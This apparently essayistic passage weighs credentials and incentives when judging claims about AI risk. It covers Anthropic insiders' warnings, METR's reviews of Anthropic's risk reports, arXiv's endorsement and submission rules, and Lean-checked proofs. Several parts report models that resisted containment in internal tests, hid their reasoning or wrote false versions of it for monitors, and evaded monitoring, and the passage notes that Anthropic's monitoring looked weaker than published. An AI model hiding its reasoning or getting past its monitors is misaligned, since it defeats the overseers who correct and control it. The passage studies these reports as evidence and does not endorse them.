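Vernon Smith's name strongly affected referees, so a speaker's honours probably have some effect on the public too. The evidence about AI risk is much weaker. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, backed it in public. That is an anecdote about attention, and people can share a post without believing it. The post might also have kept spreading without Hubinger's support.

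*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured opinions at an event at Harvard. Before it began, the audience's median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with the researchers' 5 per cent, so the audience was not typical of the public. Comparing its views before and after a talk also can't isolate the effect of the speaker's credentials, because the audience hears the arguments too. An experiment like the one with Smith's and Inoua's names could separate the two effects.

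People might accept dismissals with less argument than warnings, because "this will kill everyone" sounds like a claim that needs proof, while "no, it won't" sounds like common sense. Neither the Harvard figures nor the story about Hubinger is evidence either way. Researchers could test this in the same way, by varying the conclusion and the number of reasons as well as the name.

But some dismissals need far more evidence than the warnings they answer. If the aide starts at the researchers' median of 5 per cent, she can reach Hinton's 10 per cent with evidence only about twice as probable if there will be a catastrophe as if there won't. To get down to Ng's one in 10 million, she needs evidence more than 500,000 times as probable if there won't be a catastrophe as if there will. If she starts at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, the likelihood ratios are about 29 and 38,000. A sceptic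 could fairly reply that both starting points are too high, because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. If she started at one in a million, a ratio of 10 would be enough to reach Ng's number. Nearly all of Ng's disagreement with Hinton would then be about where to start, and she should ask Ng how he chose his starting point.

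## What working at an AI lab tells a hearer

A job at an AI lab can make a speaker better informed but less free to say what he knows. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He no longer risked embarrassing his employer, but he presumably also lost access to Google's unreleased models.

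Suppose the aide meets the engineer who left school at sixteen and now works at a famous laboratory. His job suggests that he is skilled, since the lab can choose among many applicants. He may have used models that nobody outside the company has seen. He probably owns some of its shares, and he is not one of the people who turned down or quit such a job because they thought the work was too dangerous. The table shows how each of these facts should affect the weight she gives his claims, compared with the same claims from an outsider.

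| What the job may indicate | If he is reassuring | If he is alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | more weight on technical questions | more weight on technical questions |
| Access | more weight on the company's own models | more weight on the company's own models |
| Financial and career interest | less weight | more weight, unless alarm helps him or the company |
| Self-selection | less weight, because worried people stay away | more weight, except on how powerful AI will become |

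### Skill and access

Goldman's juror can ask whether an eyewitness has good eyesight and whether he was at the scene. The engineer's skill is like good eyesight, and his access is like having been there. Access matters more in AI than in most sciences because the companies keep their best models to themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who had tried only released models would have underestimated what AI could do.

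Employees of a lab do not all have the same access to its models. One may use the newest model every day while another has never seen it. Access also goes out of date, so a researcher who resigned in September can't report how a model behaved in November.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent three years on such research, first at OpenAI. This makes him a good witness to how the two companies train models and to what his colleagues told him. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that some of them express more fear in private than to the press.

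Hubinger backed him in public, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls these warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of the prediction, but the aide now has three witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe, two of whom still work there. She should be quite sure that many of Anthropic's researchers are afraid, but much less sure that they are right, since nobody at Anthropic has seen a superintelligent AI either.

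Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If senior staff see more of the unreleased models, their greater concern is a reason to worry. But the most senior people at Anthropic include its founders, who were worried about AI before they started the company, and the company may promote people who share their views. Grace and colleagues found no such difference between senior and junior researchers in the field as a whole, so something about Anthropic probably explains the pattern there. The aide can't tell from Marks's remark alone whether senior staff are more concerned because of what they have seen or because of views they already held.

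### Speaking against one's own interest

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero describes what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which an expert and a layperson both know that the expert knows more, and the layperson has some reason to doubt that they want the same thing. He thinks philosophers have neglected these cases. One of his examples is a doctor who would like a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just one of those things that happen. Expertise makes the doctor more likely to know the truth, but it also makes it harder for the patient to notice if the doctor isn't telling it. The aide is in the same position with the engineer, and his access makes her position worse, because even the researcher she trusts can't check what he says about a secret model.

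Goldman points out that interests can distort an expert's opinion even when he states it sincerely. Someone who would get rich if the company did well may find it easier to believe that its models are safe. Goldman adds that novices find a bias especially hard to deal with when nearly everyone in a field shares it. If twenty of the engineer's colleagues also reassure the aide, their agreement adds less than it seems to, because they all own the same shares.

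A statement against the speaker's interest is usually better evidence of what he thinks than one that serves it. Suppose that 95 per cent of the employees who think their company's models are safe say so in public, while 5 per cent call them dangerous, perhaps because of a grudge. Of those who think the models are dangerous, 60 per cent still say they are safe and 40 per cent admit their fears. If the aide starts with no idea what the engineer thinks, hearing him say the models are safe raises the chance that he believes it from 50 to only 61 per cent. Hearing him say they are dangerous raises the chance that he believes that from 50 to 89 per cent.

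These numbers hold only if sounding alarmed is bad for the speaker. Ng and other critics think that AI companies gain from alarm, and some add that it raises the companies' valuations. If this led 20 per cent of the unworried employees to sound alarmed, a warning would raise the chance that the engineer was really worried to only 67 per cent.

The suspicion is reasonable, given how much money is involved. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But the suspicion fits some alarming statements much better than others. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and an investor might take this to mean that Anthropic's technology is extremely powerful.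 He also said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one, which seems unlikely to help sell shares.

Coxon's case is clearer. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). In Spence's example, schooling is evidence of ability because able workers find it easier. Similarly, giving up the shares is evidence of Coxon's sincerity because they are worth less to somebody who thinks the company may help to kill him by 2030. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so his warning could have cost him money there too.

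Even if Coxon hoped his post would make him famous, he had little reason to expect it. The post got more than 100 million views, but Mrinank Sharma's warning when he resigned from Anthropic seven months earlier had reached about a million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread further partly because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and partly because people tend to believe and repeat what they keep hearing. As he says, the larger audience doesn't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

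Giving up money shows that Coxon meant what he said, but sincere people are often wrong. Some people have given away their savings because they expected the world to end on a particular date. A hearer can use the rule about interests to tell whether a speaker believes his own words, but she needs other evidence to decide whether the belief is true.

The same rule applies to Coxon's statements that weaken his case. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to that pressure, but did not call it fake. A man who had just resigned in protest had good reason to mention a scandal if he knew of one. So the aide can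 be fairly confident that he saw no such compromise in his four months at Anthropic, and she should treat his warning as a forecast.

Hubinger's remarks need similar care. He said that the risk from current models is low and that he is concerned about future systems able to improve themselves. The State of AI complains that most headlines left out the first point. His access is most useful for judging existing models, and he was reassuring about those. His estimate of more than 10 per cent is about systems that nobody has used. It deserves weight because he has worked on the problem for years and had reasons to keep quiet, but not because he has seen something that would settle the matter.

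### Who joins and who leaves

Even if no employee had any shares, the staff of an AI lab would not be a random sample of people who understand AI. Suppose a company hires 100 researchers, half of whom think its work is too dangerous. Each year 30 per cent of the worried researchers leave, as do 10 per cent of the others. After three years about 17 worried researchers and 36 unworried ones remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50 per cent to 32 per cent. A survey of the staff would look more reassuring than it did at the start, even though nobody had changed their mind or learned anything new about the models.

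This is a reason to discount reassurance from people who stayed, and to ask former employees as well. The reason would be stronger if safety-minded staff followed Yoshua Bengio's advice to leave, which he published in October 2026 as *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Elsewhere he has argued that companies race even when people of goodwill lead them, because those that don't keep up will disappear (CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). Whether or not his advice is good for safety, following it would make the remaining employees worse witnesses, because opinion inside the labs would become calmer as worried people left. Those who left would gradually lose touch with the newest models.

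Self-selection also works in the other direction, because people who think superintelligence is centuries away, or that the idea is silly, are less likely to join a company trying to build it. Anthropic has attracted people who take extinction seriously, and The State of AI observes that someone at such a lab will occasionally act on that fear. So when Anthropic's researchers agree that AI will soon be extremely powerful, the aide should remember that many of them already believed this when they applied.

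These effects don't cancel out, because they concern different claims. Lab employees probably expect more from AI than equally skilled outsiders do, and are more hopeful that their own company can handle it. So an employee who says his company cannot handle it is disagreeing with the view that most likely brought him there, and the aide should take this more seriously than the same statement from a lifelong critic. An employee who says that progress is slower than people think deserves extra attention for the same reason.

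Group statements are harder to interpret. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The number of signatures shows that more than a few misfits are worried. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might benefit the companies already ahead.

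### More than two dozen unnamed sources

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

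Readers can't assess the skill, access or interests of sources they can't identify. Mills knew her sources' identities and could assess them, but her readers have to trust that she did it well. The number of sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the two companies employed 5,000 people and only 2 per cent had such fears, there would be 100 worried employees, and a good reporter could find two dozen of them. Colleagues also discuss these things, so several sources may have been describing the same incident.

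Mills's article is therefore good evidence that serious people inside both companies have these fears, and weaker evidence of how common they are. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The most useful parts are the specific claims about failed containment and hidden reasoning, because a person with access could check them. Anthropic's reply also supports the article slightly. A spokesperson told Mills that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", though a company that has just sold shares to the public would rather say something more reassuring.

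### What outside reviewers can see

Readers can disregard an author's professional position only if they have the whole argument. When an AI company publishes a case for the safety of its models, readers usually have only part of the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims nobody intended, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe as of July. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the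 public also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A member of the public could have read every page of the published report, made no mistakes in reasoning and still overrated the monitoring. For that reader,

P(claim | public argument, insider's opinion) ≠ P(claim | public argument).

The withheld evidence also may not resemble the published evidence. A description of how a model got past the monitors would help anyone who wanted to get past them again, so even an honest company has a reason to withhold the examples that make it look worst. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists alarming things that Anthropic did disclose, such as an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These admissions count in Anthropic's favour only if it did not quietly leave out something worse. METR's reviewers could partly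 check this, and their findings on monitoring were not reassuring.

In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but a reader might have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

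Outside reviewers are valuable because they can have an insider's access without owning shares in the company. For a longer assessment published in November, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

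METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore had to judge the reviewers' conclusion largely by what it knew about the reviewers.

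METR needs AI companies to give it access again, which is a reason not to offend them, and people who choose to work there are probably more worried about AI than most. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review. The review was critical, but Anthropic neither vetoed it nor removed anything, which suggests that the veto right had not led METR to write only praise. Earlier, in May, after seeing non-public material, METR (2026) had also found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

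The depth of a review matters as much as its independence. The October review was, by its own description, "relatively lightweight", and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers could catch bad reasoning and compare the two versions, but they could not discover an incident that Anthropic's staff had left out of both. Withheld evidence does not always matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from a few exceptions it marked, nothing the companies had redacted was important to the report's conclusions. A reader can look for such a statement before deciding how far to trust the public version.

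If the engineer tells the aide that he has watched a model evade its monitors, she could ask whether any outside reviewer has seen the records. If one has and confirms his account, she has little need to consider his shares or his reasons for staying when judging whether it happened. If the company refuses to show the records to anybody, she learns less, because it might be refusing to protect its secrets. She would then have to judge his account by what he stood to lose by telling her.

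## Deciding whose work to read when no one can read everything

The aide had only a handful of people to judge, so she could look into each of them. An editor or a grant-maker may have hundreds of submissions and time to read a tenth of them. An author's credentials can become irrelevant once someone has read the argument, but editors and grant-makers have to choose what to read before then, and they often choose by credentials.

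Suppose 200 manuscripts arrive and an editor can read 20. Forty come from authors with a relevant credential, and 10 per cent of those are good. Of the other 160, 1 per cent are good, so the pile should contain 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 good manuscripts. If she reads 20 by credentialed authors, she will find about 2 good ones, compared with about 0.6 if she picks 20 at random. Choosing by credential is therefore sensible when she has little time, and is not by itself a sign of prejudice.

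But she learns nothing about the other 160 manuscripts. If 5 per cent of them were good instead of 1 per cent, they would include 8 good ones, twice as many as the credentialed authors wrote, and she could follow her rule for thirty years without finding out.

Suppose she has a short test that 80 per cent of good manuscripts pass and 5 per cent of bad ones. If she applies it to all 200, about 4.5 good manuscripts and 9.7 bad ones will pass. She can read all 14 and will find more than twice as many good ones as before, although most of those that pass will still be bad. She would also notice if she had been wrong about the people without credentials. If 5 per cent of their manuscripts were good, she would find about six good ones among those that passed, instead of the one she expected.

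Testing takes time too. If reading a manuscript takes five hours, her 20 readings come to 100 hours. Reading the 14 that pass takes about 71, which leaves just under nine minutes to test each of the 200. If the test takes half an hour, she cannot test everybody, so credentials are still useful for deciding whom to test first. She should start with the 40 credentialed authors. Testing them all and reading the five or so who pass takes 45 hours and finds 3.2 good manuscripts. In the remaining 55 hours, she can test about 70 of the others and read those who pass, which adds about 0.6. If she picks the 70 at random, she will also learn something about the 90 she does not test.

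### What a short test can be

A useful test is much easier to pass with good work than with bad work. The quickest is to look for a claim precise enough to be wrong. "Safety training may have hidden drawbacks" is too vague to pass, but "After this training, the model lied less often when it was told that people were watching, and as often as before when it wasn't" is precise enough. An editor can apply this test in a minute, but it is weak because an AI model can produce any number of precise falsehoods. Precision is useful mainly because it lets somebody check the claim.

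If the claim is based on a computer experiment, the editor can ask for the code and have someone rerun it. Running it on new data is better, because a fluke that the author picked out from many tests will probably not happen again. Even if the result is the same, the author may have misinterpreted it.

Forecasts take longer to check but need no expertise to score. Suppose competent forecasters get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and incompetent ones get 60 per cent. Getting 16 out of 20 right has a likelihood ratio of about 6, the same as a doctorate in the earlier example of an established field. Getting four out of five right has a ratio of only 1.6, so an author who mentions a few successful predictions has given little evidence of competence. The ratio of 6 also assumes that the questions were independent, but questions about AI progress often aren't.

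A grant-maker can also use work samples, which predict job performance better than years of education do. She might send every applicant the same short description of a flawed experiment and ask what is wrong with it. If this takes two hours and 200 people apply, they will spend 400 hours in total and most will get nothing in return, so it makes sense to use a quicker test first. Applicants can also give the description to an AI model, so it would be safer to ask them about the experiment in conversation.

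Whoever runs the test should hide the names first, as in anonymous review. This applies to AI reviewers as well, since famous names sway most of them.

### How arXiv decides who may post

arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. People posting in a subject for the first time generally need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. The endorser does not have to check that the paper is right. He should know the author or see the paper, and he should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field.

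Until January 2026, most newcomers at universities could skip this step because an email address from a recognised institution was enough. On 21 January, arXiv stopped accepting the address by itself. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said that fraudulent submissions were rising, that AI had generated a large fraction of them, and that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026).

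An institutional address was always a crude sign of standing, since even first-year students have one. It probably worked because few of them could write anything that looked like a research paper. Once an AI model could write such a paper in an afternoon, the address became much weaker evidence.

The new rule treats newcomers inside and outside universities more alike, but it is still much easier on those inside. arXiv advises people to ask an endorser who knows them personally, such as a thesis adviser, but the self-taught man has no adviser and would have to write to strangers. In mathematics, automatic endorsement now requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper with a co-author (arXiv, *Math Endorsement*), so someone who has the paper but no institution still has to ask. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, says that arXiv refused to make an exception even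 after the researcher disclosed a disability. That is one side's account, but a rule with no exceptions will keep out some good work. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, had the same problem with AI-written papers and was reluctant to restrict authors without an affiliation, though it said it might ask "independent researchers" for more proof of identity.

Endorsement also shifts the work of reading to the endorsers, who are busy too. Monperrus, a researcher who endorses newcomers, publishes his procedure. He asks for the full draft, skims it, and runs it through an AI review to catch papers that are clearly not ready. This looks much fairer to unknown authors than judging by their email address, provided the AI reviewer is any good.

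Endorsement was one of several changes. In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. 404 Media reports that AI had flooded the section with papers that were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule matters for AI risk because much of the writing on it takes the form of position papers. In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence can be a citation to a nonexistent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. These are excellent quick tests, since anybody can look up a reference in a minute and careful authors very rarely invent one.

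Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years. From 1 October, arXiv has therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and using up the volunteer moderators' time, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks.

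Suppose AI tools add 800 bad manuscripts, all from people without credentials, to the editor's 200. The same test now lets through about 54, far more than she can read. The table shows how many good ones she should expect to find if she reads at most 20.

| How she chooses | 200 manuscripts | 1,000 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Credentialed authors only | 2 | 2 |
| Short test, then at random among those that pass | 4.5 | 1.7 |
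| Short test, then credentialed authors first | 4.5 | 3.6 |

With 1,000 manuscripts, the test alone does slightly worse than credentials alone, and she does best by using both. The table ignores the time spent testing, which would rise fivefold. People without credentials who do good work are much worse off than before, though their work is no worse. A stricter test would help them most. If only 1 per cent of bad manuscripts passed, about 14 manuscripts in all would get through, and she could again read every one.

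A cap like arXiv's is cruder than a test, but it has the merit of giving a Nobel laureate and a self-taught man the same two submissions a month. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much people can read, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. She is right about what the cap does, but until arXiv has better tests, its moderators' reading time limits that pace anyway. The cap has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October.

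### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now has a test that bad work almost never passes. The history of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in about 2008, shows the test's value. The conjecture can be described using a dial that always reads between 0 and 1 and a large number of on-off switches that move it, alone or in small groups. Roughly, the conjecture is that if the reading varies much, at least one switch must make a real difference, however many switches there are. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that if this is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

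In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Few people were better qualified to check it than Aaronson, who had posed the problem. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he describes reading the proof from start to finish, taking some standard facts on trust, and concluding "It's great!" He had missed what looked like a fatal flaw in one of its lemmas. Another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, found it, and Keller and Klein retracted the proof.

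In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that its AI research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks that each step follows once someone has written the theorem and its proof in a formal language. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he has not yet understood the proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because experts have gone over it and understood it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case in August, had already written an exposition.

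Neither reason has anything to do with who produced the proof. A startup's AI system has no degree, and it would not have mattered if it had one, because Lean would reject the same mistakes in a proof by anybody. The check also moves most of the work from the reader to the author. Birch needed more than a year to satisfy himself that Heegner was right. If Heegner could have attached a Lean file in 1952, a sceptic could have run it over lunch. (Heegner would first have had to write out the whole theory of complex multiplication in Lean, which might have taken him longer than the proof.)

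People must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about. If someone formalising "for every number there is a larger prime" leaves out the word "prime", Lean will accept a proof of the trivial statement that remains. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists many ways an automatic translation can go wrong, such as dropping an assumption, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from serious work, an OpenAI manuscript about a two-dimensional object whose formal version leaves out the requirement that it be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

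Qiu and colleagues also tested whether AI models can spot such mismatches. The best model judged 83 per cent of 197 cases correctly. The true figure may be lower, because another model from the same company had drafted the answer key and a person decided only the cases that the drafting model was unsure about. For now, someone who knows the subject should read the statement. This takes much less work than reading the proof, though in a large project the statement may depend on definitions in many files.

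It helps to check the formal statement of a problem before anyone claims a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which reviewers check as contributors add them. Contributors have still had to correct 291 that did not match their intended meaning. Because the statements are written in advance, an author can't choose a convenient version of the problem afterwards. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, a formal proof of a statement already in the collection confirmed it.

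A certificate covers the formal proof, not the accompanying article. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's draft of one proof contained a gap, which a second AI system silently repaired while translating the draft into Lean. The mathematicians discovered this only afterwards and had to translate the Lean proof back into English to see what had changed. Anyone who had trusted the draft because Lean had verified the theorem would have believed a true result on the basis of an incomplete proof.

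Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is worth knowing. Experts had agreed for years that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture mattered, so its proof got attention at once. Aaronson says that AI now solves old problems so quickly that he could not write about each one, and he wonders when people will have time to digest the solutions. A correct proof of something nobody has heard of still has to compete for readers, and whether it gets any may well depend on its author's name.

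### What could be checked in the dispute over AI risk

Critics of the essay that argues in ten steps that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 doubt the steps, for instance that governments will respond too slowly, and no proof assistant can check those. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the steps, but few critics deny that it does. Even that check would require exact definitions of "catastrophe" and "misaligned", and people would argue about whether the definitions captured what they feared.

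Some work on AI risk is already mathematics, so Lean could check results such as the guarantees that MIRI's researchers proved for their methods of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. This would have done little for MIRI in 2016, because the reviewers mostly complained that its results were unimportant or impractical, not that the proofs were wrong. Trying to formalise functional decision theory might have been more useful. Lean would accept a proof of anything under the impossible supposition that Schwarz objected to, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have seen very early that ordinary logic could not express what they meant.

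Other researchers may also be able to check the claim about deceptive models by repeating the experiments. If the self-taught man used a model that anyone can download and published his code, they could do this without knowing anything about him. If the professor used a company's unreleased model, outsiders could not repeat her experiments, so they would have to rely on her reputation more than on his.

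Other parts can be partly checked. A security engineer who says that a model could escape from a certain kind of sandbox can demonstrate it on a copy. Both speakers could write down how often they expect next year's models to hide their deception, and anyone could score those predictions when the models come out. But the catastrophe depends on much more capable systems, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-run risks.

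A grant-maker who relied only on such tests would fund a lot of sound work on narrow questions and very little on how governments behave, or on whether findings about today's models will hold for later ones. In the original example, the short test left 14 manuscripts, and she could read 20. She could use the other six readings for essays that failed only because they contained nothing to test. Her best evidence for choosing those essays may be the authors' credentials and the opinion of someone who has read the essays.
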